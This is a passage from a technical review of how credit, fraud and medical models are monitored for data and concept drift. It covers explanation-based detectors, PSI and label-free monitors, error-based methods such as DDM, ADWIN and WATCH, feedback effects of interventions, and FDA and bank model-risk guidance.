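The two papers appear to contradict each other mostly because they compare different things. In the bank example, the average size of income's contribution is 6 points (the average of 7, 5, 7 and 5), and for debt it is 8. After the change, only the applicants with both problems and those with neither are left. Income's average is still 6 (the average of 7 and 5) and debt's is still 8 (the average of 9 and 7), so a ranking by average attribution size would not change. But a classifier that used each applicant's attributions would detect that the income and debt combinations (+5, −9) and (−7, +7) had disappeared.

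Mougan and colleagues look at individual attributions, while Zafar and colleagues look at the order of the averages. The ranking method also performed poorly in Mougan and colleagues' comparison, with a correlation of 0.52 on the artificial data against 0.99 for the full distribution. These results support the narrower criticism that an unchanged list of top features is weak evidence of an unchanged model.

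Zafar and colleagues attribute the stability to SHAP being a local method, but that does not seem to be the cause. Each SHAP value is local, but they average the values over the whole test set, which produces a global ranking. Their surrogate tree is also global. The relevant difference is that averaging discards most of the information, while fitting a new tree adds variation of its own.

The two papers also judge success differently. Mougan's team counts a signal as successful if it tracks changes in the inputs that matter to the model, while Zafar's team wants a warning of lost performance. A good score on the first measure doesn't guarantee a good score on the second. Testing the explanation-shift classifier on the FMMO conditions would show how often its alarms coincide with a fall in AUC, but nobody has tried this yet, although it would require fairly few resources.

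### Old explanations of fraud alerts

Besides changes in attributions, an auditor has to consider whether an explanation from last year still describes what the model does now. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this on the IEEE-CIS data, a large public set of card transactions. The model was an Isolation Forest, which doesn't use fraud labels. It splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods of 59,054 transactions each.

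Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had significantly different distributions in the later periods. Two statistical tests showed no sign of concept drift, so the experiment was a fair test of the effect of covariate shift alone.

Fidelity has a different meaning here from the one used for extracted rules. Ozechi took the five features that an explanation ranked highest for a transaction, replaced their values with the medians from the training period, and measured how much the model's score moved:

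relative score change = |new score − old score| / |old score|

If the explanation has identified the features that matter, replacing them should change the score a lot. Replacing the top feature changed it about 24 times as much as replacing a random one, so the explanations did contain real information.

For the model that Ozechi left unchanged, the effect of replacing the top five features fell from 0.0349 in the first period to 0.0317 in the fourth, a loss of 9.1%. Models retrained on single later periods lost between 3.5% and 10.7%. Ozechi then applied the unchanged model's explanations to newer models, each retrained on all the data up to a given period. The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of the new models' own explanations, and at least 13 times the effect of random features. The gap between old and new explanations didn't widen over the four periods.

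An investigator who relied on an old explanation would therefore have a partly correct account of the new model. The simple remedy is to produce new explanations at every update. Rotterdam, which retrained its model every year and replaced many of its inputs, should at least have done this.

The 9.1% is harder to interpret because even an accurate explanation can lose some of this measured effect when its five features cover less of what the model does. The top five of the 376 features held only 18% of the total attribution in the first period, so they summarized little of the model even then. Their share fell to 17% in the fourth period as the scores came to depend on more features.

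The unchanged model also got worse at detecting fraud over the same periods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The area under its precision-recall curve, a related measure, fell by 46%. Ozechi acknowledges that detection and fidelity fell together, but still concludes that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of fidelity. This experiment doesn't support that conclusion, since the detection metrics fell much more than fidelity did. A fidelity test does have the advantage of working before the fraud labels arrive, but a 9% drop in fidelity might not stand out from normal variation. The study also covers only one data set, one kind of model and one explanation method.

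### Profile Drift Detection

Dar and Cavus (2024), in *From XAI to MLOps*, compare a model's partial dependence plots, which they call profiles, over time. Their method, Profile Drift Detection, draws the profile for the model's most important input on each new batch of data and calculates three distances from the earlier profile: the gap between the curves, the gap between their slopes, and the share of points at which one curve rises while the other falls. It normally raises an alarm only if all three distances exceed their thresholds, which are the differences between the profiles for the training and test data.

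The alarm needs no outcome labels, because drawing a profile takes only the model and a batch of inputs. A developer still needs labels to train the model and find its most important input, and to retrain the model after an alarm. In the experiments, the labels for each batch were available immediately, but a lender could not count on that.

Dar and Cavus present the method as a detector of concept drift, but a change in P(Y|X) alone doesn't change the profile until someone retrains the model. For example, when they divided Hyperplane, an artificial data set for testing drift detectors, into 30 batches, the method never raised an alarm for either model they tested. Logistic regression averaged 52% accuracy and a random forest 51%, about as good as tossing a coin. A detector that tracks the distance between the model's mistakes, and so needs labels, prompted enough retraining to keep the two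 models at 83% and 80%.

The method did better on Australian electricity data. Over 30 batches, it raised 12 alarms for logistic regression, and the model averaged 74% accuracy. Most of the rival detectors raised an alarm for every batch, and the model reached 71% with them. For a random forest, the method matched the accuracy of most rivals with three alarms instead of 30. Fewer alarms mean fewer retrainings, and the developer can also use the profile to see where the model has changed. In one batch, the random forest's profile had changed in the lowest range of electricity prices in New South Wales.

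But the number of alarms depends heavily on the settings. For a decision tree on the Hyperplane data, the method raised one alarm with 10 batches, 15 alarms with 20 batches, and one alarm with 30 batches. Dar and Cavus also warn that tracking only the most important input can miss drift in the others, and that tracking all of them takes more computation.

### Explaining a drift that somebody has already noticed

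Explanations may be more useful for diagnosing drift after it has been detected than for detecting it. A bank that sees its approval rate fall, for example, wants to know which applicants account for the change. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question by applying Shapley values to changes in the population. It attributes the fall to changes in the shares of applicants in different subgroups, rather than to the features of one applicant, and uses the branches of a decision tree to define those subgroups.

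Suppose a model approves 20% of unemployed applicants, 50% of employed people with a low income and 90% of other employed people. (The figures are invented.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a job | 80% | 60% |
| Employed applicants with a low income | 50% | 25% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 56% |

The approval rate has fallen by only four points because two larger changes partly offset each other. If only employment had changed, the rate would be 50%, and if only the income mix had changed, it would be 68%. Averaging over the two possible orders, as before, attributes −11 points to employment and +7 to income.

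For a model made of many trees, the method analyses each tree separately and picks the one that leaves the least of the shift unexplained. In an example with breast cancer records, a forest of 100 trees predicted a malignancy rate 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The best tree left 0.4% of this difference unexplained and the worst left 31.2%. A single change in the cases accounted for most of the difference. For a neural network, the method grows a surrogate tree to explain the shift, so the tree doesn't have to imitate the network in other respects.

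ShapShift needs no labels, but it explains changes in the average prediction, not in accuracy. If the bank's model had kept approving the same share of people while more of them defaulted, ShapShift would have had no change to explain. Bewley and colleagues mention related methods that explain a loss of performance instead, but these need outcomes or further assumptions.

Causal explanations start from a diagram of which factors influence which. Bewley and colleagues describe one such method, by Budhathoki and co-authors, that uses Shapley values to divide a change in an outcome among the links in the diagram. If defaults rise, the method could separate the effect of more people losing their jobs from the effect of job losses leading to default more often. These effects call for different responses, because only the second means the old relation between inputs and outcome no longer holds.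 The method needs an accurate diagram, though, and a bank may not know enough about its borrowers to draw one.

A group counterfactual is a single change in the inputs that would reverse the model's decision for most of a group. For applicants refused a loan, this might be 5,000 less debt. If the figure is 9,000 after the model is retrained, the bank can see how its lending standard has changed. Neuro-symbolic models combine a neural network with explicit rules, so a developer can make a similar comparison by checking which rules changed when the model learned from new outcomes. Both comparisons have to wait until there are enough new outcomes to retrain the model.

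## Monitoring credit and fraud models when outcomes arrive late

A bank that approves a loan today may not find out for years whether that was a mistake. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud, where the label arrives only after a disputed payment or an investigation. Cases of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. Unlike Rotterdam, which had no labels for people it never investigated, a lender eventually learns the outcome of every loan it makes, but it has to decide what to monitor in the meantime.

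### Comparing new applicants with old ones

Many banks use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a quantity, such as the model's score, into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band at approval with the share now:

PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here is an invented example.

| Predicted risk | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution |
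|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |

The PSI is 0.24. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift, but Solozobov uses 0.25 for credit, so this bank would get an alarm under the first threshold but not the second. The PSI also doesn't show the direction of a shift. It would still be 0.24 if the shares had moved from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, which would mean the applicants had become safer. Movement within a band doesn't change the PSI.

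PSI measures how large a difference is. A two-sample test measures whether the difference could be due to chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which in the table is at least 20 percentage points (50% against 30% in the lowest band). With samples of n and m applicants, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly

1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

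The smallest statistically significant difference is 14 points for two samples of 200 and 0.6 points for two samples of 100,000, so a large lender will find significant changes in almost everything. Solozobov cites a study of supply chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

A bank can also estimate performance from the model's predicted risks. If the model is well calibrated, the predicted risks of the approved applicants add up to the expected number of defaults. At the bank in the earlier example, 600 approved applicants with an average predicted risk of 5% give a forecast of 30 defaults. The forecast goes up if riskier people apply, which makes it more informative than a PSI. But in the recession the applicants looked the same, so the forecast would have stayed at 30 while 90 people defaulted. The method assumes that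 the model is still well calibrated, which is no longer true after concept drift.

Other label-free signals include disagreement between several models, the share of applications that staff reject or review by hand, and changes in the attributions of the model's output. Each can reveal something that the others miss. A PSI on the inputs can raise false alarms, and a PSI on the scores can miss changes that cancel out, as in Mougan's experiments on artificial data.

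### The Lending Club experiment

Solozobov tested four label-free monitors on 1,370,742 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. He trained a logistic regression on the loans from 2008 and left it unchanged for the next ten years. Two monitors were the PSI of the scores and the PSI of the inputs. The other two measured the model's confidence, one using prediction entropy, which is highest when the model gives a 50% risk, and the other using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of old and new confidence levels.

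He ran the monitors on the real data and on three altered versions. One had random noise in income, the debt-to-income ratio and the use of revolving credit. Another had the same noise, and some of the recorded outcomes were also flipped, so that a default became a repayment or the reverse. The last had flipped outcomes only. The alterations grew over the years and reached full strength in 2013:

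| Data for 2013 | PSI of scores | PSI of inputs | Entropy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise, and 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| 25% of outcomes flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Over the whole period, the noise raised the population stability index (PSI) of the inputs by up to 1.84 and that of the scores by up to 0.92. Flipping the outcomes changed none of the monitored values in any year. A companion study of 590,540 card transactions showed the same pattern.

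Solozobov concludes that the monitors can distinguish injected damage from natural drift, but a bank could not have used them to do so. The distinction depends on comparing altered data with an unaltered copy, which he acknowledges exists only in an experiment. A bank would receive one alarm combining the four monitors, each either on or off. From 2012 onwards, all four were on even for the real data because borrowers had changed so much since 2008, so the injected noise changed the combined alarm in only one year out of ten. A bank that updated its model and reference data more often would have had a more useful alarm.

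The confidence monitors also moved in the wrong direction in 2013. Entropy fell from 0.765 to 0.736, so the model became slightly more confident when its inputs got worse. This is plausible for a logistic regression, because extreme inputs push its output towards 0% or 100%.

The study did not measure the model's own error rate, so it is unclear whether the alarms on the real data coincided with worse predictions. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, but that alone doesn't show that the model became worse at ranking borrowers.

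### Why statistics of the inputs cannot detect pure concept drift

The zeros for the flipped outcomes follow from a short proof. Let T(X) be any statistic that an analyst computes from the inputs of the new cases. It can involve the model too, since the scores of a fixed model are themselves a function of X. An alarm goes off when T(X) lands in some range A, so

P(alarm) = P(T(X) ∈ A)

The probability of an alarm depends only on P(X), which is how often each combination of inputs occurs, so it stays the same if only P(Y|X) changes. A test that gives a false alarm in 5% of months will therefore still raise an alarm in 5% of months after pure concept drift, however severe the drift is.

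In the experiment, the monitors received the same inputs and scores whether or not Solozobov had flipped the outcomes, so they had to return the same figures unless the code had a bug. He fairly describes this result as a verification of the set-up, but his abstract also lists it among three findings. The loan data add no evidence for it, because random numbers would also have given zero differences.

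Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models could reveal concept drift, but if all the models are fixed, their disagreement is also a function of X, so the proof still applies. Disagreement could reveal concept drift if one of the models had learned from recent outcomes. Some firms already make this kind of comparison by running a newer "challenger" beside the model in use.

Assumptions can extend what label-free monitoring detects. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that a lack of labels doesn't limit a detector to covariate shift if the analyst can assume something about the change. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), for example, assumes label shift, as in the invented clinic. There, the share of visitors with a cough rose from 10.7% to 17% in the outbreak. If 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy still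 cough, the share of ill visitors, π, follows from

0.8 × π + 0.1 × (1 − π) = 0.17

which gives π = 10%, the correct answer. This is consistent with the proof, because the outbreak changed P(X) as well. But if only 1% of visitors were ill and hay fever had raised the cough rate of the healthy to about 16%, the clinic would also count 17% with a cough. The calculation would again report 10% ill, and nothing in the count of coughs could show that it was wrong.

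### Using labels as they arrive

Lenders learn about defaults sooner than full repayments. A borrower can default on a three-year loan after four months, but nobody repaying on schedule will have finished by then. An analyst who counts only loans with a final outcome will therefore greatly overestimate the default rate among recent loans. Comparing loans of the same age is better. For example, an analyst can compare the share of this year's borrowers who missed three payments in their first six months with last year's share. This gives a warning after six months instead of three years, as long as early missed payments still predict default.

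Error-based detectors automate such comparisons. João Gama and others published one of the earliest, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in 2004. It processes labelled cases one at a time:

1. Update the model's error rate p and its standard error, s = √(p × (1 − p) / n), where n is the number of cases so far.
2. Store the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
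3. Give a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and start saving the new cases.
4. Declare drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, retrain the model on the saved cases and start again.

Suppose a model gets 10% of its first 1,000 loans wrong, so s is 0.95 percentage points. The warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the error rate on new loans then doubles to 20%, DDM will typically give a warning after about 110 more loans and declare drift after about 240. If the rate doubled after 10,000 loans instead, DDM would need about 640 more to declare drift, because the earlier loans dilute the recent errors.

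ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, discards old cases instead. It keeps a window of recent errors and, after each new label, considers every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than

ε = √( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n / δ) )

it drops the oldest cases and reports a change. Here n is the size of the whole window and δ controls the risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 old loans, the same doubling of errors and δ at 0.05, ADWIN needs about 1,600 new loans by this formula. That is the price of checking every possible split without too many false alarms, though versions that take the variance of the errors into account need fewer.

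Either method detects pure concept drift once the errors appear. But a detector that uses 18-month-old loans describes decisions from 18 months ago, and the bank may have made tens of thousands more since then.

### Small audits and error rates by group

In fraud detection, a bank can shorten the wait for outcomes by having analysts investigate a sample of payments. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) recommends that such a sample include cases the monitor did not flag, since otherwise nobody finds the failures it misses. For the same reason, the bank's sample should include payments the fraud model let through.

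Analysts need to weight the sample when they check flagged payments at a higher rate than unflagged ones. In a hypothetical month, a model flags 2,000 of 100,000 payments. Analysts check 200 of the flagged payments and find 60 frauds, then check 980 of the others and find 2. The model flagged 97% of the 62 frauds in the sample, but each flagged payment in the sample represents 10 payments, while each unflagged one represents 100. The weighted estimate is therefore 600 frauds flagged and 200 missed, which means the model catches about 75% of fraud. This estimate is uncertain, because finding one more fraud among the unflagged payments would have lowered it to 67%.

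An audit is less useful for loans because an analyst can check whether an applicant's income was recorded correctly, but cannot establish today whether she will repay in 2028.

With labels, a bank can also calculate the error rate for each group of customers. If a tenth of its customers are self-employed and their error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the overall rate may rise only from 10% to 11%, which may look like ordinary variation. However, each group has fewer labels, so its error rate takes longer to estimate. If a bank tracks many groups, some will also show an increase by chance.

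### Finding the source of the errors

SHAP can apply the same calculation to a model's loss on a case instead of its score, dividing the error among the features. A positive contribution then means that a feature made the prediction worse. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, applied this to a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. To test the method, they swapped the codes of two operating rooms partway through the data. The model's overall error showed no visible change, but the room's contribution to the error jumped at the time of the swap. Plotting contributions over time also revealed a period of corrupted hospital records that had gone unnoticed.

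This is a good case for using explanations in monitoring, and it works because the calculation includes the outcome, Y. A hospital knows the same day how long a procedure took, but a lender could draw the same plot only for loans old enough to have outcomes.

A bank may also want to know how much of an increase in errors comes from new kinds of applicants and how much from concept drift. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values for this, with the changes themselves as the players. The value of a set of changes is the loss of performance if only those changes had happened. Suppose a model has these error rates (the figures are invented):

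| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are unemployed | 20% | 40% |
| Error rate, employed | 5% | 10% |
| Error rate, unemployed | 20% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | 8% | 18% |

If only the share of unemployed applicants had changed, the overall error rate would be 11%. If only the error rates within the two groups had changed, it would be 14%. Averaging over the two orders in which these changes can be applied attributes 3.5 points of the 10-point increase to the mix of applicants and 6.5 to the changes within the groups. Because the mix accounts for only about a third of the increase, advertising to different customers would not be enough to reverse it.

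Zhang and colleagues estimate these hypothetical error rates by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This requires labelled cases from both periods, and every kind of case in the new data must also occur in the old. The analyst must also know which variables cause which. In the paper's example, a model's squared error increases by the same amount whether the inputs cause the outcome and the inputs have changed, or the outcome causes the inputs and the outcome has changed. The correct attribution differs between these two situations, and in general no analysis of the data can establish which one applies.

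### Tests for harmful shifts only

Many shifts do no damage, and staff who receive an alarm for each one will soon ignore them all. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, a paper from J.P. Morgan, try to raise an alarm only when a model's errors increase. They start from a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the true error rate and makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but needs a label for every new case. To avoid the labels, they train a second model to predict from the inputs how large the first model's error will be. On labelled data, they choose a cut-off above which most cases really do have large errors. In use, the better of their two tests amounts to this:

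share of cases above the cut-off now > share above it in the original data + a tolerance + margins for chance

The margins are valid no matter how often someone checks the result. The second model can be poor, since it only has to separate large errors from small ones. In tests on four data sets, including one on home-equity credit, that model usually explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. The method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with real differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts with about 2% false alarms. Any increase in error counted as harmful there, so some of the missed shifts were presumably slight.

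The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that cases wrongly landing above the cut-off do not become more common than they were in the original data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. But the guarantee does not protect a bank against missed alarms. In a recession that leaves the applicants' features (X) unchanged, the assumption can hold while the test raises no alarm, because the share of cases above the cut-off depends only on those features.

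*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that looks for new cases where the original data don't determine the right prediction. D3M considers alternative models that agree with the deployed one on the original population, and looks for the one that disagrees with it most on the new cases. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is unusually large compared with the disagreement on fresh samples from the original population. Searching every alternative is impractical for large families of models, so D3M samples them, and some of the sampled models may not agree with the deployed one on the original data. The method is useful for cases like the invented bank's freelance applicants, since two models trained on salaried applicants can give freelancers very different scores. It can't detect pure concept drift, because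 it uses only the new inputs and the models' predictions.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, do use outcomes in their main test. It gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the gap between prediction and outcome, and calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of cases at least as strange. If nothing has changed, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The test then works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against that. A bet on small p-values multiplies the stake by

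1 − (p − 0.5)

so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, and eight in a row turn the stake into 23. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a bank could set its alarm there.

WATCH gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, so that harmless changes in the population don't set off the alarm. A second test uses the inputs alone. If the main alarm goes off while the inputs look unchanged, WATCH diagnoses concept drift. If the inputs have changed too much for any weighting to correct, it diagnoses extreme covariate shift. A recession that changes both the applicants and their chances of repaying could be hard to classify this way. The guarantee also depends on correct weights and on a technical condition that earlier versions of the paper omitted. Prinster and colleagues added it and report that their practical claims are unaffected.

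WATCH is the only one of these methods that can detect a pure change in P(Y|X), but for a loan it has to wait for the outcome as long as DDM does.

### When a decision changes the outcome

Even after the wait, some labels no longer measure what the model predicted, because acting on the prediction changed or removed them. When a fraud model blocks a payment, for example, nobody disputes it, so no dispute can show whether it was fraudulent. Naveed and colleagues include the loss of labels through corrective action among the reasons outcomes are unavailable. In the sepsis studies, an alert could look correct because it prompted the tests and treatment that define a case. A successful intervention makes a correct prediction look wrong by preventing the predicted outcome.

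Suppose a bank's model gives 100 borrowers a 40% risk of default. The bank offers them lower payments, and only 20 default. An analyst who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model predicts twice the real risk. If the bank retrains the model on these outcomes, the new model will rate such borrowers as fairly safe. The bank will then stop offering them help, and 40 in 100 will default. This is the asthma problem from the Pittsburgh hospitals, except that here the model's own output led the bank to intervene.

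The most reliable remedy is to not act on the model's prediction in a small random share of cases. A bank could let through 1% of the payments its model would block. If the model would block 2,000 payments a month and 8 of the 20 the bank lets through turn out to be fraudulent, the model's blocks are right about 40% of the time. With only 20 cases the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the bank would have to combine several months. It also has to accept some fraud to get this information. A lender could similarly approve a few applicants the model would refuse, though this could leave some of them with debts they can't repay. A hospital can't use this method for sepsis, because it would have to withhold treatment from patients suspected of having it.

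A cheaper option is to record every action and score, then compare borrowers who received help with similar borrowers who didn't. An analyst can give extra weight to the unhelped borrowers who most resemble the helped ones. This works only if the records contain every reason staff had for choosing whom to help. If staff offered help to borrowers who sounded worried on the phone, and nobody wrote that down, the comparison will be misleading.

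When the model's threshold determines who gets help, the bank can compare borrowers just above it with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. This shows what the help achieves near the threshold but gives little evidence about borrowers with much higher scores. Naveed and colleagues still consider monitoring under intervention an open problem.

### What practitioners monitor

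The review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources on monitoring in real use: 37 academic sources and 57 preprints, tool websites and similar material. The properties monitored most often in these sources include changes in inputs, changes in predictions, and operational measures such as speed and cost. Concept drift appears least often, in only two sources.

That figure somewhat overstates the neglect. The review has a separate category for predictive performance, which many more sources cover. Anyone who compares predictions with outcomes, as supervisors expect banks to do, will notice the damage from concept drift whether or not they call it that. The review is also based on published sources, 39 of which are websites for tools, so it may not reflect what a typical bank does.

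There is little evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation of monitoring in live use. Fifteen sources identify missing or late outcomes as a problem, and eight propose ways to address it, mostly substitute measures whose reliability nobody has established.

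Detection and alerting are largely automatic, but people still mostly choose thresholds and find causes themselves. Practitioners complain of false and badly prioritised alarms. Sources most often mention the difficulty of locating a fault among connected components (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). A bank with an accurate detector could therefore still lose months because nobody knows who should respond.

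### Decision models that are language models

If a language model only answers "approve" or "refuse", a bank can monitor it much like any other decision model, using the same late outcomes. The inputs are harder to compare, because free text doesn't fall into bands like income does. Monitoring tools usually convert the text into lists of numbers called embeddings and measure how much these have changed over time.

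When the output is a longer text, such as an assessment of an applicant, there may be no single correct answer to wait for. Many tools use a second language model to grade the text for accuracy, relevance or safety. The grade is available immediately, but it is a substitute for expert judgement, just as a PSI is a substitute for an error rate. A grader given only the application and the assessment also has no information about whether similar applicants have started to default. Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing grades with human assessments across different models, subjects and periods. Of the 50 sources in their review that cover generative AI, 33 are tool websites, so there is little independent evidence on how well the graders perform.

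Some systems also retrieve documents or use other software before they answer. The final answer can then be correct even when a step was faulty, such as a credit check on the wrong person, so the bank needs a record of each step as well as the decision. The supplier may also update the language model without the bank changing anything. The bank would detect this change on the same day, without any outcome labels, by rerunning a fixed set of old applications.

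## Monitoring duties for medical devices, banks and EU high-risk systems

Drift detectors and audits help only if somebody has a duty, or at least a reason, to run them. US law on medical devices, US guidance on models in banks, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act cover models like those in the cases above. All three start from a statement of what a model is for, but they differ in who has to check that the statement still holds. In 2026, US regulators replaced the bank guidance with a looser version, the EU postponed its main duties, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still asking the public how to monitor medical AI.

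### Medical devices in the United States

Software that helps diagnose or treat a disease can count as a medical device, and the FDA reviews most such software before a manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer states an intended use, which is the device's general purpose, and indications for use, which name the condition and the patients. For example, the indications might be "to flag possible lung nodules on chest X-rays of adults", and the FDA would then review evidence only for that use.

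A doctor who runs the program on a ten-year-old's X-ray is using it outside its indications, or off-label. This is generally legal because the federal device statute lets doctors use any legally marketed device on their patients for any condition. The manufacturer may not promote the use, though, and would need a new FDA decision to add children to the indications. This freedom is sensible for a single patient with no better option, but it is harder to defend if a hospital runs every child's X-ray through the program, since that changes the population and nobody has to measure how well the program works on children.

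A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device, which would make regular retraining very slow. Since 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The plan for the nodule program might allow yearly retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of nodules in a fixed set of test images.

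A change plan can therefore speed up the response to drift. It can't turn the nodule program into a pneumonia program, because the changes have to stay within the intended use. The plan also mainly permits changes rather than requiring them, so a manufacturer that never looks for drift can leave it unused.

Manufacturers must handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These duties work better for a broken pump than for a decision model that becomes less accurate. If the nodule program starts to miss 40% of nodules instead of 10%, each missed nodule looks like one difficult X-ray, and no single radiologist sees enough misses to notice the change. The FDA can demand follow-up studies for particular devices, but there is no general duty to keep measuring accuracy.

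FDA acknowledged the problem in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment. The agency notes that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which were never meant to predict behaviour in a changing hospital. It asks which measures people use after deployment, over what period, with what data, and how user behaviour affects performance. It also asks what should trigger a closer evaluation and how to define a decline in performance. A rule would have to answer these questions, but FDA states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance.

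On 18 August 2026, the FDA followed with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which sought feedback on monitoring after sale, among other topics (FDA, 2026). The paper considers ranking devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks open-ended inputs make it harder to confine such a device to its intended use. Within one conversation, a chatbot can go from explaining test results to advising a patient what to do about them. The FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes any difference.

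The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could get useful devices to patients sooner, but it relies on the monitoring being done. Hundreds of hospitals ran the first Epic sepsis model for about three years before outsiders published a test of it. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the manufacturer of a generative device may also have to monitor a foundation model that another company supplies and changes. The agency's paper isn't draft guidance either. Comments closed on 19 October, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

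In the US, an understandable explanation can help exempt a program from FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to doctors, on conditions that include letting the doctor independently review the basis for each recommendation. This is reasonable if the doctor can check the reasoning for the patient at hand, but the doctor still can't tell from the explanation whether the program has remained accurate.

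### Banks and the two sources of model risk

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7. Its central idea, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is that model risk comes mainly from errors in the model and from people using it wrongly or misunderstanding its limits. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

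The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) adds that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if a bank uses it outside the environment it was designed for. A bank may do this on purpose, by applying the model to a new product or market, or inadvertently, because market conditions or customers have changed. The guidance therefore treats both concept drift and a change of use as departures from the intended environment. On this view, the invented bank misused its credit model as soon as the recession started, even though its staff were using it as before.

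A manager can't justify using the model just by saying it was approved, because it was approved for conditions that no longer exist.

The 2011 guidance divides validation into three parts. The first checks the model's design, assumptions and data. *Ongoing monitoring* checks that the bank has installed the model correctly and is using it as intended, that the inputs are still accurate and suitable, and that any extension beyond the original scope is valid. Monitoring also includes comparing the model with alternatives and analysing overrides, which occur when staff ignore or reverse the output. *Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened, over a period outside the training data.

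For the invented bank, outcomes analysis is a short calculation. The model forecast 30 defaults among 600 approved loans. If defaults are independent of each other, the count should be within

30 ± 1.96 × √(600 × 0.05 × 0.95)

or about 20 to 40, in 95% of years. The bank had 90. (Defaults tend to come in clusters, so a careful analyst would allow a wider range, but not that wide.) For loans that take years to mature, the guidance asks for early-warning measures from shortly after launch, as a complement to the full comparison. If outcomes stay outside the acceptable range, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model. It should also review every model at least once a year.

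Under the guidance, validators should generally have no stake in whether the model passes, and the staff who control risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Users can challenge a model too, but the FDIC's text warns that they are less likely to object when a wrong output works in their favour. For example, a loan officer on commission may not complain that a model approves too many people.

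### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies withdrew all this guidance and issued a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main structure, including outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It repeats that an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. When a model is used beyond its intended purpose, the guidance recommends considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls.

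The guidance has lost much of its earlier detail. It no longer sets a minimum of one review a year, its monitoring section no longer mentions overrides, and its governance section no longer gives control staff explicit authority to restrict a model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC had generally used a threshold of $1 billion for its version. The definition of model risk has also narrowed from "adverse consequences" to "adverse financial consequences".

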